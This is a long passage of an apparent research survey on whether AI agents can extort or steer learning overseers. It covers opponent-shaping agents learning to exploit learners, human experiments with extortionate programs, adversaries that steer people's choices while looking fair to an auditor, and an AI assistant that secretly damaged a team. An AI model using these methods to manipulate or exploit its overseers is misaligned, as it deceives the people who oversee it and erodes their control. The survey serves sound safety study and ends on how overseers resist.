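An agent can sometimes profit from knowing the overseer's update rule even when the overseer's own records contain random errors. In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis study zero-sum games in which the overseer's cumulative scores contain noise that the agent cannot observe. If the agent knows the update rule and can predict the overseer's average response, and that response leaves something to exploit, it can still earn an extra amount on the order of √T over T periods, the same rate as without noise. This gain is small, about 0.01 per period over 10,000 periods, ignoring constants. It can be larger if the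 overseer's learning rate falls faster than the usual 1/√t, but the no-regret guarantee means that the total grows more slowly than T in a zero-sum game. In other games, the agent's extra earnings can grow in proportion to T.

### How hard is it to compute the best plan?

Even an agent that knows the payoffs and the exact update rule still has to find a good sequence of moves. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) gave the first proof that this can be computationally hard when the game is not zero-sum. That proof concerned an overseer that always picks the action with the best record, and it ruled out only plans within a constant total of the best. Assos and colleagues then showed that, against multiplicative weights, no efficient method can always get within a fixed amount per round of the best plan, unless P = NP. (Most computer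 scientists believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.)

*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to a broad class of mean-based learners. The problem remains hard even when the agent can play a mix of actions in every round and is compared only with the best sequence of single actions.

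Their proof turns a puzzle about networks into a game. The puzzle is to find a large set of points in a network, no two of which have a link between them. In the game, the agent earns points only by "harvesting" a network point while the overseer plays the matching response. The steps are as follows:

- The agent begins with a setup phase that lowers the score of every rewarding response to −k.
- To use a point, it plays an activation move for 3k/2 rounds, which raises the matching response's score to k/2 and puts it in the lead.
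- It then harvests the point for k/2 rounds, earning about 1 each time, while the score falls back to 0.
- Each link has an "alarm" response, whose score rises when the agent activates the point at either end. If the agent activates both ends, the alarm's score reaches 3k/2. The overseer then plays the alarm and the agent earns nothing.

The agent's profit therefore depends on how many unlinked points it can find. An efficient method for near-optimal steering would also tell networks with a large unlinked set from networks with only small ones, which is NP-hard.

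The theorem describes the worst cases in a family of games that grow with the horizon, so it does not rule out profitable steering in a small game. For a network of 100 points, the proof uses a game in which the agent has 201 actions and plays more than 600 million rounds. The theorem also concerns plans that are close to the best possible, but to profit from steering, an agent needs only a plan that earns more than it could otherwise.

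In the two-by-three game, an agent could consider only plans that switch once from Top to Bottom, so it would only have to choose when to switch. It could find the best switching time, without any theory of why it works, by testing all 1,000 possibilities on a simulated overseer. This would take about a million simulated rounds, a trivial amount of computing. Against an overseer that always picks the action with the highest score, switching after 400 rounds earns an average of 0.32, after 500 rounds 0.90, and after 600 rounds 0.68.

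Researchers have also solved several special cases. Guo and Mu (2023), in *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*, found that the best play against multiplicative weights in zero-sum games with two actions per player follows a repeating cycle except for a short stretch. For one class of small games, *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) shows that solving a few linear programs gives the best plan against a mean-based learner. Assos and colleagues list other efficient methods for auctions, contracts and learners with a short memory.

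Zero-sum games of any size are also easier. If the agent can predict the overseer's current mixed strategy, it can play the best reply in each round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the agent's total payoff then falls short of the best possible plan's by at most the overseer's regret, so the gap per round shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

We know much less about the cases between these easy ones and the constructed hard ones. The hardness proof relies on exact payoffs, and Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to those payoffs would make good plans easy to find. An agent might also find a profitable plan by trial and error during training, without solving the planning problem.

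## Do trained AI agents learn to extort other learners?

Trained agents do learn to extort other learners in small repeated games. Since 2018, machine-learning researchers have trained agents against opponents that are also learning, and several of these agents have ended up with much more than an equal share of the payoff. Some settled on a fixed strategy much like Press and Dyson's. Others got the learner to cooperate and then defected before it could adjust, which can earn more than any extortionate strategy.

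### A game whose moves are whole games

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to score well in the current episode and treats the other player as part of the surroundings. Two agents trained this way in the prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting. To learn steering, an agent needs to be rewarded over a longer period. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, set this up as a "meta-game", in which each move is a whole episode of the ordinary game:

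1. The agent and the learner start with random strategies.
2. They play one episode of the repeated game.
3. The learner changes its strategy to raise its own score, on the assumption that the agent's strategy will stay the same.
4. The agent chooses its strategy for the next episode.
5. After a set number of episodes, the training algorithm adds up the agent's payoffs from all of them and makes high totals more likely in future. A new learner then takes the old one's place.

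Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, both sides are defecting, and an episode lasts 20 rounds. Suppose also that the agent can teach the learner to cooperate by giving up all 20 of its points in one episode. Training that rewards each episode separately will discourage this teaching. Over five episodes, though, an agent that teaches in the first and cooperates with the learner in the other four earns 240 points, compared with 100 for constant defection.

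### LOLA and the known update rule

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, works out the agent's influence from an explicit model of the learner. Let x be the agent's strategy, y the learner's, and s_X(x, y) the agent's score. An ordinary learner in the agent's position would follow the slope of s_X with y held fixed. LOLA follows the slope of

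s_X(x, y + Δy(x)),

where Δy(x) is the step that the learner is about to take. A change in x affects this score directly, and also indirectly by altering the learner's step. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) separates the two effects into a direct term and a "shaping term", and treats LOLA as one case of a more general method. The agent could instead differentiate through an update to the other player's beliefs, for example.

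LOLA became known for producing cooperation. Its inventors were surprised when their agents rediscovered tit for tat, according to the retrospective *AI Finds A Way* (2026). LOLA is a weak means of extortion because it usually looks only a step or so ahead. It also needs the learner's parameters, payoffs and update rule, and relies on second derivatives, which are noisy when the agent has to estimate them from play. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adds that the computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

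### M-FOS and the learner that lags behind

Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, learns by trial and error which sequences of strategies lead to high total payoffs, without using a model of the learner's update rule. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments, it could still see the learner's current strategy after every update. An agent would not normally have this information about a human overseer.

The learner updated 100 times in each run. The payoffs were 0 for defecting alone, −1 for mutual cooperation, −2 for mutual defection and −3 for cooperating alone. The "naive learner" in the table is a payoff-climbing learner.

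| Pairing | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA against a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS against a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |

LOLA scored higher than its opponent but below −1, the score for mutual cooperation. M-FOS scored above −1 against both opponents. Its averages include the time it spent teaching them, so its gains outweighed any losses from teaching.

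The naive learner scored −2.14, below the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. An extortionate strategy can't push the learner below −2 and still profit, because the agent would fall below −2 too. M-FOS exploited the learner's delay in responding. It first played tit for tat until the learner was cooperating often, then switched back and forth between a strategy resembling extortion and plain defection. Each time M-FOS defected, the learner needed several updates to respond and kept cooperating in the meantime.

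To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues removed the delay by training M-FOS against an opponent that saw the agent's next strategy and took a thousand small steps toward the best response before playing. M-FOS then averaged −0.71, and the possible pairs of scores under its strategy lay close to a straight line that favored M-FOS. Lu and colleagues based their claim that M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to discover zero-determinant extortion on this result. They judged the match to extortion from a plot and did not fit an extortion factor. If the opponent always cooperated, −0.71 would mean that the agent cooperated in 71% of rounds and the opponent averaged −1.58, which gives an extortion factor of about 3.

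The results also depended on the training algorithm. Lu and colleagues tried both PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly makes random changes to the best-scoring agents, and reported the better result for each opponent. Only the genetic version exploited LOLA. The PPO version and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, close to mutual cooperation. Against the naive learner, the genetic version averaged −0.745 and the learner averaged −1.69. Both did better than under mutual defection, but the agent gained about four times as much as the learner. The genetic version therefore came closer to extortion in Press and Dyson's sense than the PPO version did, even though it scored lower against this opponent.

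### How closely do learned strategies match the theory?

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, made a more direct comparison, using an agent whose single memory-one strategy stayed fixed while a naive learner adapted to it. Training then changed the strategy to raise the agent's total reward over the learner's entire learning process. Even agents that began by always defecting learned to draw the learner into unequal cooperation.

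The payoffs were 2, 1, 0 and −1, and with these the extortionate strategies have the form

(1 − φ(χ − 1), 1 − φ(1 + 2χ), φ(χ + 2), 0).

Here φ sets how sharply the agent reacts, like the divisor of 26 in the earlier example. With χ = 3 and φ = 1/14, the strategy is (6/7, 1/2, 5/14, 0). For each of 64 training runs, Meulemans and colleagues found the values of χ and φ that brought this formula closest to the learned strategy. The formula fitted the learned strategies well and 64 random strategies poorly. This comparison of fitting errors supports the view that the learned strategies have an extortionate form, but it does not establish how large a share they demanded.

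We should not expect these agents to match the theory exactly, because the theory concerns long-run averages, while training also rewarded the agents for what they earned as the learner was still adapting. A strategy that gets the learner to adapt quickly can earn more than one that holds the ratio exactly.

The same researchers tested whether a fixed strategy alone could make a learner comply. They trained two LOLA agents that looked 20 learning steps ahead, held one of the resulting strategies fixed, and trained a new naive learner against it. The new learner gave in to unequal cooperation, as Chen and Zinger's theorem would lead us to expect when a learner that keeps adjusting to raise its own payoff faces an extortionate strategy.

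They also trained an agent with a memory of earlier episodes, which let it change its behavior as the learner changed. This agent behaved more like M-FOS, getting the learner to defect less in the early episodes and exploiting this toward the end.

Training the agent required a correction for the fact that real learners update on batches of games. The learner in this experiment updated after 16 parallel games, so a move in one game had only about a sixteenth of the influence on the next update. Earlier methods gave too much weight to the immediate payoff, which obscured the move's much weaker effect on later episodes. With the correction, the agent learned to steer the learner. The same network trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the start and earned less.

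The effect also appeared in a game with more than two moves, a small grid world where two players collect apples that grow faster when somebody cleans a polluted river. The trained agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. The learners were still better off than with agents trained by the other methods, because the players spent less time freezing each other out of the game and there were more apples to collect.

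### Language models as agent and learner

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) reports the first such experiment with language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, builds on SHAPER, which Khan and colleagues introduced in 2024. SHAPER combines the two components of M-FOS, one that plays and one that directs it across episodes, into a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes. Standard language models have no such internal memory, so ShapeLLM puts a record of past play in the prompt.

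Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, and each chose its move by answering with one letter. Both prompts listed the two sides' payoffs and the moves in the last round. The agent's prompt also gave a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. The agent had no access to the learner's weights or update rule, so it could detect learning only from changes in play.

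The agent and the learner played trials of five 20-round episodes, with five games in parallel. The learner updated its weights after each episode to raise its score in that episode. The agent updated only at the end of the trial, to raise its total over all five. After 200 to 300 rounds of training, each pair played 100 more games. The table gives average payoffs per round. For pairs that included a ShapeLLM agent, these come from five training runs.

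| Game | Two ordinary learners | ShapeLLM agent | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |

The prisoner's dilemma payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0. Under these payoffs, no extortionate strategy can earn more than 3.67, however large its extortion factor, or leave its opponent below 1. The agent scored 3.96 and the learner 0.10, so the agent defected while the learner cooperated in at least 96% of rounds. The agent cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and slowly withdrew most of its remaining cooperation.

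This is profit without compliance in the earlier sense, because the learner could have raised its payoff from 0.10 to about 1 by defecting. One likely reason it did not is that it learned only from the moves it made, and a model that almost always cooperates gets little data on what defection would earn. The final games came after training, so they do not show whether the learner would have recovered with further training.

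The result in matching pennies also suggests that the learner was weak. In this game the agent wins a point if both players choose the same side of a coin and loses one if they differ. The learner could have broken even on average by choosing at random, but it lost almost every round. A no-regret learner could not keep losing at this rate. Garcia Segura and colleagues report that they lowered the learning rate for this game because even two ordinary learners fell into predictable play with the standard settings.

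The game of Chicken is closer to extortion in the everyday sense. Two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. If both go straight, each gets −5. Early in training, the agent learned to go straight nearly every time, so the learner's best response was to swerve and get 1 rather than crash and get −5. Two ordinary learners also settled into one going straight and the other swerving, but either could end up with the higher payoff.

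### Checks on the language-model result

To test whether the agent had won because of its better information, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a count of the outcomes so far in the episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still ended up at 1.00. In chicken, the advantage came from the opponent's initial habits. The better-informed player first averaged 2.60 to its opponent's 1.38, but it got 1.00 to its opponent's 3.00 when the researchers changed the letters that stood for the opponent's moves, which also changed those habits.

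This check does not separate the effect of a longer record from that of a reward over several episodes. The extra information disappeared at the end of each episode, while the ShapeLLM agent's record covered the whole trial.

How often the opponent initially cooperated made little difference to the scores. By choosing different letters to label the moves, the researchers made opponents that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent averaged between 3.95 and 3.99 against them, while the opponents averaged 0.07 or less. The agent had to cooperate for longer to win over the less cooperative opponents.

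The wording of the prompt mattered more. When the prompt laid out the payoffs in a table, the agent's average fell to 3.50 and the opponent's rose to 0.53. When the prompt listed the two moves in reverse order, both models cooperated almost every time at the start, and in some runs neither tried the other move. After the researchers added a temporary reward for varied play, the agent reached 3.99.

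The researchers also adjusted the agent's training settings for each game and for some opponents, but left the learner's mostly unchanged. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, the agent's learning rate was a tenth of the learner's and it updated a fifth as often, so it adapted more slowly than the learner, as an extortionist needs to. Each final test paired an agent with the opponent it had trained alongside, so it is harder to tell how the agent would have done against a new learner.

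### Is it the strategy or the way it changes?

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a control that separates extortion by a fixed strategy from steering by a changing one. Its system, DUOS, learns an update rule for the agent's own strategy. Once trained, DUOS uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in the game, without access to the other player's strategy or update rule.

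Over 50 matches of 20 rounds, DUOS brought a naive learner from cooperating about half the time to cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS itself cooperated in only 16.4%. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS using its final strategy throughout, the learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds. Unlike an extortionate strategy, which can bring about cooperation by itself, the final strategy worked only after DUOS had led the learner toward cooperation in stages.

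Lee and colleagues also retrained earlier methods and tested them all against the same kind of naive learner. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 3 per round if both cooperate, and a player who defects alone earns 5.

| Trained agent | Agent's average | Naive learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| DUOS | 3.96 | 0.90 |
| M-FOS | 3.88 | 1.08 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.57 |
| LOLA, estimating the learner's strategy | 2.90 | 2.60 |
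| Reconstruction of the method by Meulemans and colleagues | 2.02 | 1.93 |

The first three scored higher than they would have from mutual cooperation. LOLA fell short of that score, as it had in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. The low score in the last row is weaker evidence, because Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct the method without released code, and their version reproduced only one of the two original experiments they tried. SHAPER's agent also scored slightly below the standard they had set for a faithful copy.

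The profits came within 1,000 rounds, much sooner than they would from the overseer in the earlier example, which learned from occasional trials. The naive learner here had an advantage that few overseers have, because after each match it received the agent's exact strategy and calculated which small change would raise its own score most. It could therefore respond to that strategy without having to infer it from results affected by chance. The language models in the ShapeLLM experiment had to learn from actual play, but they updated after every episode.

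### What the learners lacked, and what the agents were rewarded for

The learners in these experiments had few defenses. They did not account for the possibility that the agent might be steering them, and they could not leave the game or change its rules. They also updated at fixed times, whereas a person who noticed the agent cooperating less might respond at once. The agent had many chances during training to learn what each update would do.

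Experiments with larger models have so far tested somewhat different abilities. Piche and colleagues trained language models with ordinary reinforcement learning in several bargaining and cooperation games, and the models became greedy. The trained models could exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model than gemma-2-2b-it, when it ran with little reasoning effort. GPT-OSS-120B's weights were fixed, so the trained models were taking advantage of an overly cooperative opponent rather than steering its training. A model with fixed weights may still adapt within a conversation, and in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) an agent learned to extort a model that did so.

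Another reason the agents took so much is that researchers trained them to maximize their own payoffs in games where exploitation yielded the most. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried a prisoner's dilemma in which the ShapeLLM agent got 6 for mutual cooperation instead of 3, while its opponent's payoffs stayed the same. Two ordinary learners with these payoffs still defected and got 1 each. The ShapeLLM agent led its opponent into mutual cooperation, averaging 5.88 while the opponent averaged 2.86. In stag hunt, where both players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone may get nothing, the agent raised both players' averages from 1.30 to 3.96.

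## Do people give in to an extorting program?

People give in to an extortionate program only under some conditions. In the first experiment to test this, most participants withheld full cooperation, and the extortionate program earned less than a generous one. In a later experiment, people who knew they were playing a computer and had 500 rounds to learn cooperated about three quarters of the time by the end. Other researchers have gone beyond fixed strategies by building programs that use a trained model of people's choices to steer them.

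### Sixty rounds with an unknown opponent

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 biology students in Kiel and Hamburg each played 60 rounds against one of four programs. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, with each point worth ten cents. The strongly extortionate program used (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), the more reactive version of the χ = 3 strategy. The students did not know how long the game would last, and the instructions did not reveal whether they faced a computer or one another.

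| Program | Factor | Students | Program's average per round | Its average if the student always cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 3 | 16 | €0.192 | €0.373 |
| Mildly extortionate | 1.5 | 14 | €0.208 | €0.331 |
| Mildly generous | 1.5 | 14 | €0.235 | €0.300 |
| Strongly generous | 3 | 16 | €0.237 | €0.300 |

Even in so short a game, the extortionate programs enforced unequal payoffs and outscored every student they faced. Students who met the strong version earned about €0.128 per round, and the program's gain over mutual defection was about 3.3 times theirs, close to the intended factor of 3.

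Students cooperated much less with the extortionate programs (34.2% of rounds) than with the generous ones (67.7%). With the generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With the extortionate programs, it rose from 30% to 40%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing against extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 playing against generous ones.

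The extortionate programs therefore won every match but earned less than the generous ones. None of the four programs averaged €0.30, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

### What refusal costs each side

A student who withholds cooperation from an extortionate program loses money, but the program loses more. Hilbe and colleagues estimated both losses by comparing students who played against the strongly extortionate program and cooperated at different rates. Cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost the student €0.011 per round and the program €0.029. The program therefore lost about 2.6 cents for each cent the student gave up, a ratio close to those in experiments where people can pay to fine each other.

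Researchers could not easily make this calculation for two human players. If the other player always defects, defecting back is the best response rather than a punishment. Here the program's rule was known, so it was clear that refusing to give in lowered a player's own payoff.

The theory predicts a ratio equal to the extortion factor, which is 3 here. The estimate of 2.6 comes from only 16 people. With a factor of 10, the program would lose ten cents for each cent the person gave up. A resentful overseer can therefore do the same harm to a greedier agent while giving up less.

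It is harder to tell whether the students meant to punish anyone, because they may just not have had time to learn that cooperating earned them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the generous programs were equally complex and rewarded cooperation similarly, yet students learned to cooperate with them. More than half the participants also wrote afterward that a concern for equality had affected their decisions.

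A simpler explanation, that people reciprocate the program's last move, could account for most of the difference. Across the experiment, students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. A player who followed those two rates against every program would, in the long run, cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortionate programs and 63% with the generous ones, fairly close to the observed 34% and 68%. The extortionate programs open by defecting and never restart cooperation after a mutual defection, so a reciprocating player has little cooperation to return. People may reciprocate because they care about fairness, but the habit protects them from extortion even if they don't recognize it.

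Cooperation with extortion was also low in a shorter online experiment. De Melo and Terada (2020), in *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation*, had 321 people play 20 rounds against the same two strong programs, with every payoff two points higher. Participants believed they were playing other people. They cooperated about 31 percentage points less often with the extortionate program than with the generous one.

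Each program also had an animated face. For some participants, it showed joy after mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting them, and for others the reverse. The friendlier pattern increased cooperation with the generous program but made no detectable difference with the extortionate one. Participants rated the extortionate program's emotions as less genuine than the generous program's (3.98 versus 4.94 on a seven-point scale).

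### Five hundred rounds with a known computer

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that the German students had lacked time to learn and had treated the program as a person. For *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, they recruited 256 students at Zhejiang University and used the same strong extortionate and generous programs. Some students played at least 60 rounds and others at least 500, and half were told that their opponent was a computer. Combining these conditions with the two programs made eight groups of 32.

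| Rounds | Told it was a computer? | Which program earned more? | Cooperation with the extortionate program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate, 2.943 to 2.263 | Rose |
| 500 | No | Generous | Fell |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference | No clear trend |
| 60 | No | Generous | No clear trend |

The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when the game was long and there was disclosure. In that condition, students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the whole game, they cooperated with it about as often as with the generous program (68% compared with 65%), and it earned more because it took more from a similar amount of cooperation. Given the linear relation each program enforces between its own score and the student's, the programs' scores imply that students averaged about 1.65 against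 the extortionate program and about 2.75 against the generous one.

This is the best evidence that people can comply with extortion, but it is weaker evidence that extortion is profitable, because beating a generous program is easier than beating mutual cooperation, which earns 3 per round. Half the extortionate programs averaged more than 3, but the average across all of them was 2.943. In the last 60 rounds it rose to 3.127. If the students had kept cooperating at that level, the programs would have needed about 225 more rounds to match the total from constant mutual cooperation.

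### Why did time and disclosure matter?

Part of Wang and colleagues' explanation is that the program's moves are partly random, and players have little time in a 60-round game to work out what the moves depend on and then profit from it.

But a longer game was not enough by itself to make people give in. Students who played 500 rounds without being told about the computer cooperated less with the extortionate program as the game went on, even though cooperating would have earned them the most.

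The other part of the explanation is that people expect less fairness from a machine. Students who knew they faced a computer were more willing to cooperate after it defected. They may have felt there was nobody to resent.

The design cannot separate this from a purely financial motive. The informed students heard that they faced a fixed computer program, while the others heard only that they faced a fixed opponent. Even students who care only about money may refuse if they think the opponent is a person who might relent, whereas refusing cannot change a fixed program. To tell the two motives apart, the researchers would have needed a human opponent who everyone knew was bound to a fixed strategy. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat such an opponent like a computer.

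The distinction matters for AI systems because an overseer usually knows an agent is a machine but has good reason to think its behavior can change. Overseers might be easy to extort if the result came from people demanding less fairness from a machine, but they might not be if it came from a belief that refusing was pointless.

Extra practice cannot fully explain the differences between the long and short versions of the game, because scores and cooperation rates already differed in the first 60 rounds, before the extra rounds began. The students also knew the minimum length of the game, and a player who expects hundreds more rounds has more reason to experiment early.

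Even in the condition that favored extortion, some students never became more cooperative. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether these students had failed to see that cooperating would earn them more or had seen it and refused anyway.

### When people do the extorting

Human players rarely extort each other in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they do so more often when the situation rewards it. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 51 pairs of students play 49 rounds. In some pairs, only one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the other, and in others either player could. Players in the pairs with a bonus earned an average of about €9 from the game itself.

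The bonus reduced cooperation from 55% to 35% of rounds, and average earnings fell from €0.231 to about €0.19 per round. Several players who won it behaved much like extortionists. Their partners earned more by cooperating, but this raised the winners' earnings faster. The partners often defected in protest, and the winners did not respond by cooperating more. Without the bonus, the winners would have earned less than the generous-looking players in pairs that had no bonus.

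Becks and Milinski acknowledge that this was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. They also looked for the pattern only in pairs where one player finished well ahead, which made it easier to find. There is firmer evidence that people will keep up an arrangement that loses both sides money if someone outside the game pays them for winning. An agent whose training rewarded it for outscoring others could have the same incentive.

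Power over the other player has a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others. In some groups, that student could replace a partner every ten rounds with someone who was waiting and earning nothing. Thirteen of the 29 students with this power met the researchers' criteria for extortion, compared with one of the 17 without it.

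The extortioners averaged 27.1 cents per interaction, compared with 22.1 for others who had the same power to replace their partners. The extortioners' partners averaged only 16.1 cents. Extortion was profitable here because a partner who refused risked losing the whole income, not just the disputed share. But the extortioners still earned less than the 30 cents available from mutual cooperation. In most oversight arrangements, the overseer can replace the agent, which should work against an agent that tries extortion.

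*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) did find people who earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. The experiment used a trust game in which one player does best by trusting the other as long as the other cooperates more than a quarter of the time. This game resembles the earlier one in which an agent is honest just often enough for the overseer to trust it. Partners changed every round. Some players in the trusting role saw only what their new partner had done in the previous round, while others saw how often that partner had cooperated so far.

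When partners could see the whole record, 10 of 29 trusted players averaged more than 4, the payoff for mutual cooperation. When participants instead submitted their strategies in advance, 17 of 29 did. When partners saw only the last move, none of the 27 trusted players averaged more than 4 by either method.

A trusting player who sees one defection cannot tell a partner who defects a quarter of the time from one who always defects. With her partner's full record, she can insist on a minimum rate of cooperation and overlook single defections. Nobody who had the full record insisted on perfect cooperation, and about a fifth of the trusting players would accept a partner who cooperated only a quarter of the time. The trusted players often chose to cooperate about three quarters of the time.

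D'Arcangelo and colleagues call a strategy extortionate if it earns more than mutual cooperation would when the opponent plays its best response. This is broader than Press and Dyson's definition, since the player cooperates at a fixed rate and does not enforce a ratio between the scores. It is perhaps closer to what an agent with a published reliability record could do.

### Steering people with a model of how they choose

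An agent that can predict how people learn does not have to wait for them to discover that compliance pays. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such an agent in three steps:

1. They trained a neural network to predict people's next choices from their earlier choices and rewards.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person toward a goal.
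3. They ran the adversary with new participants. The first network followed each person's choices and passed its estimate of the person's current state to the adversary.

The adversary needed far more practice than human volunteers could give, so it did all of its training on the simulation.

In the first task, participants chose between two squares 100 times and tried to collect rewards. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, and its goal was to get participants to choose one target square more often. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not reward the target square more often than the other.

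The researchers trained the prediction network on 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. Participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target several times in a row. Once the simulated person had settled on that square, the adversary assigned rewards to the other one when the person was unlikely to choose it. This used up the required 25 rewards without the person noticing them. If the person switched to the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. An auditor who checked only the total rewards on offer would have found that the two squares were treated equally.

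The adversary depended on an accurate model of how the learner responds to rewards, and did much worse against a different kind of reward learner from the one it was trained on. When trained on human data, it got simulated people to choose the target 76.4% of the time, but a Q-learning program only 55.2%. When trained on the Q-learning program, it got that program to choose the target 73.4% of the time and simulated people 58.1%.

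In a second task, the adversary could have some effect without receiving any information about how each person was doing. Participants had to press a key for most symbols and hold back for a rare one, and the adversary could change only the order of the symbols. Participants made an average of 11.7 errors when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was closer to a relationship between an agent and an overseer. In each of ten rounds, a participant received 20 units and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the result. The researchers built the prediction network from data on 232 people who had played against random repayments. They then trained one adversary to maximize its own earnings and another to equalize the two sides' earnings.

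The self-interested adversary, which played 209 people, began with generous repayments to build trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than either random repayments or the fair adversary did. The fair adversary, which used the same model of human behavior and played 155 people, produced the smallest gap between the two sides' earnings.

In a later comparison, *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the self-interested adversary made 273 units on average. Its steering worked against real people, but it earned less than the 300 units each side would have made if participants had invested everything and the adversary had returned half. Like the trained agents that led other learners into cooperation and then defected, it relied on changing its behavior over time, so the result is weak evidence of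 how people respond to a fixed extortionate strategy.

Each game was brief and the stakes were low, with participants earning a cent per unit or reward. In the task with the two squares, the adversary also controlled the payoffs. An agent would have comparable power over an overseer only if it controlled much of the feedback the overseer learned from.

Later work found similar results with people. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes a competition in which researchers submitted methods for biasing people's choices, again with 100 choices and 25 rewards per option. Some entries fixed the rewards in advance, and others adjusted them as the person chose. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) reports that quantitative models of choice shaped behavior most successfully in such a task.

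In *Learning to Lie*, an AI assistant joined a team of people who did not know it was working against them. It learned how their trust changed and used this to damage the group's decisions. A model built from data predicted the members' opinions of their teammates best, but one based on cognitive psychology was nearly as accurate, and an assistant using either could harm the team. An agent might therefore be able to start from published psychology instead of a long record of a particular overseer. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues have since analyzed how adversarial rewards steer people and proposed a way to audit reward schedules for such steering.

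### The same method against language models

An automated overseer might be easier to steer, because an agent's developer could query it thousands of times to build the prediction network. Zhang and colleagues repeated the choice and trust experiments with four language models instead of people, training a separate adversary for each model.

| Participant | Target choices before steering | Target choices with the adversary | Self-interested adversary's earnings in the trust game |
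|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 50% | 70% | 273 |
| GPT-3.5 | 30% | 68% | 377 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 93% | Less than GPT-4 earned |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 94% | 205 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 95% | Less than DeepSeek-V3 earned |

These models are old, and the percentages may not hold for current ones. The contrast between the two tasks is more informative. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 tended to settle on whichever option gave a reward first, so the adversary could establish their preference early and then hide the other option's rewards. GPT-3.5 kept trying both options, as people did, and was harder to steer.

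In the trust game, GPT-3.5 was the easiest to exploit because it kept investing after poor repayments. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 rarely invested more than half their money, even after generous repayments, and the self-interested adversary had to keep repaying them so that they would continue to invest. Because of this caution, they steadily reduced their investments with the fair adversary too, and both sides earned little.

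## How can an overseer resist?

An overseer can escape any unequal split by always withholding latitude, but it then earns only 1 per period. With a better defense, the overseer would give up less payoff to get fairer terms from the agent or to be free of it.

### Refusing the terms

Press and Dyson suggest that an overseer can resist in one way by treating the interaction as an ultimatum game. If the overseer realizes that the agent can change its strategy, it can reject the unequal split, which lowers both sides' payoffs, and hope that the agent reduces its extortion factor.

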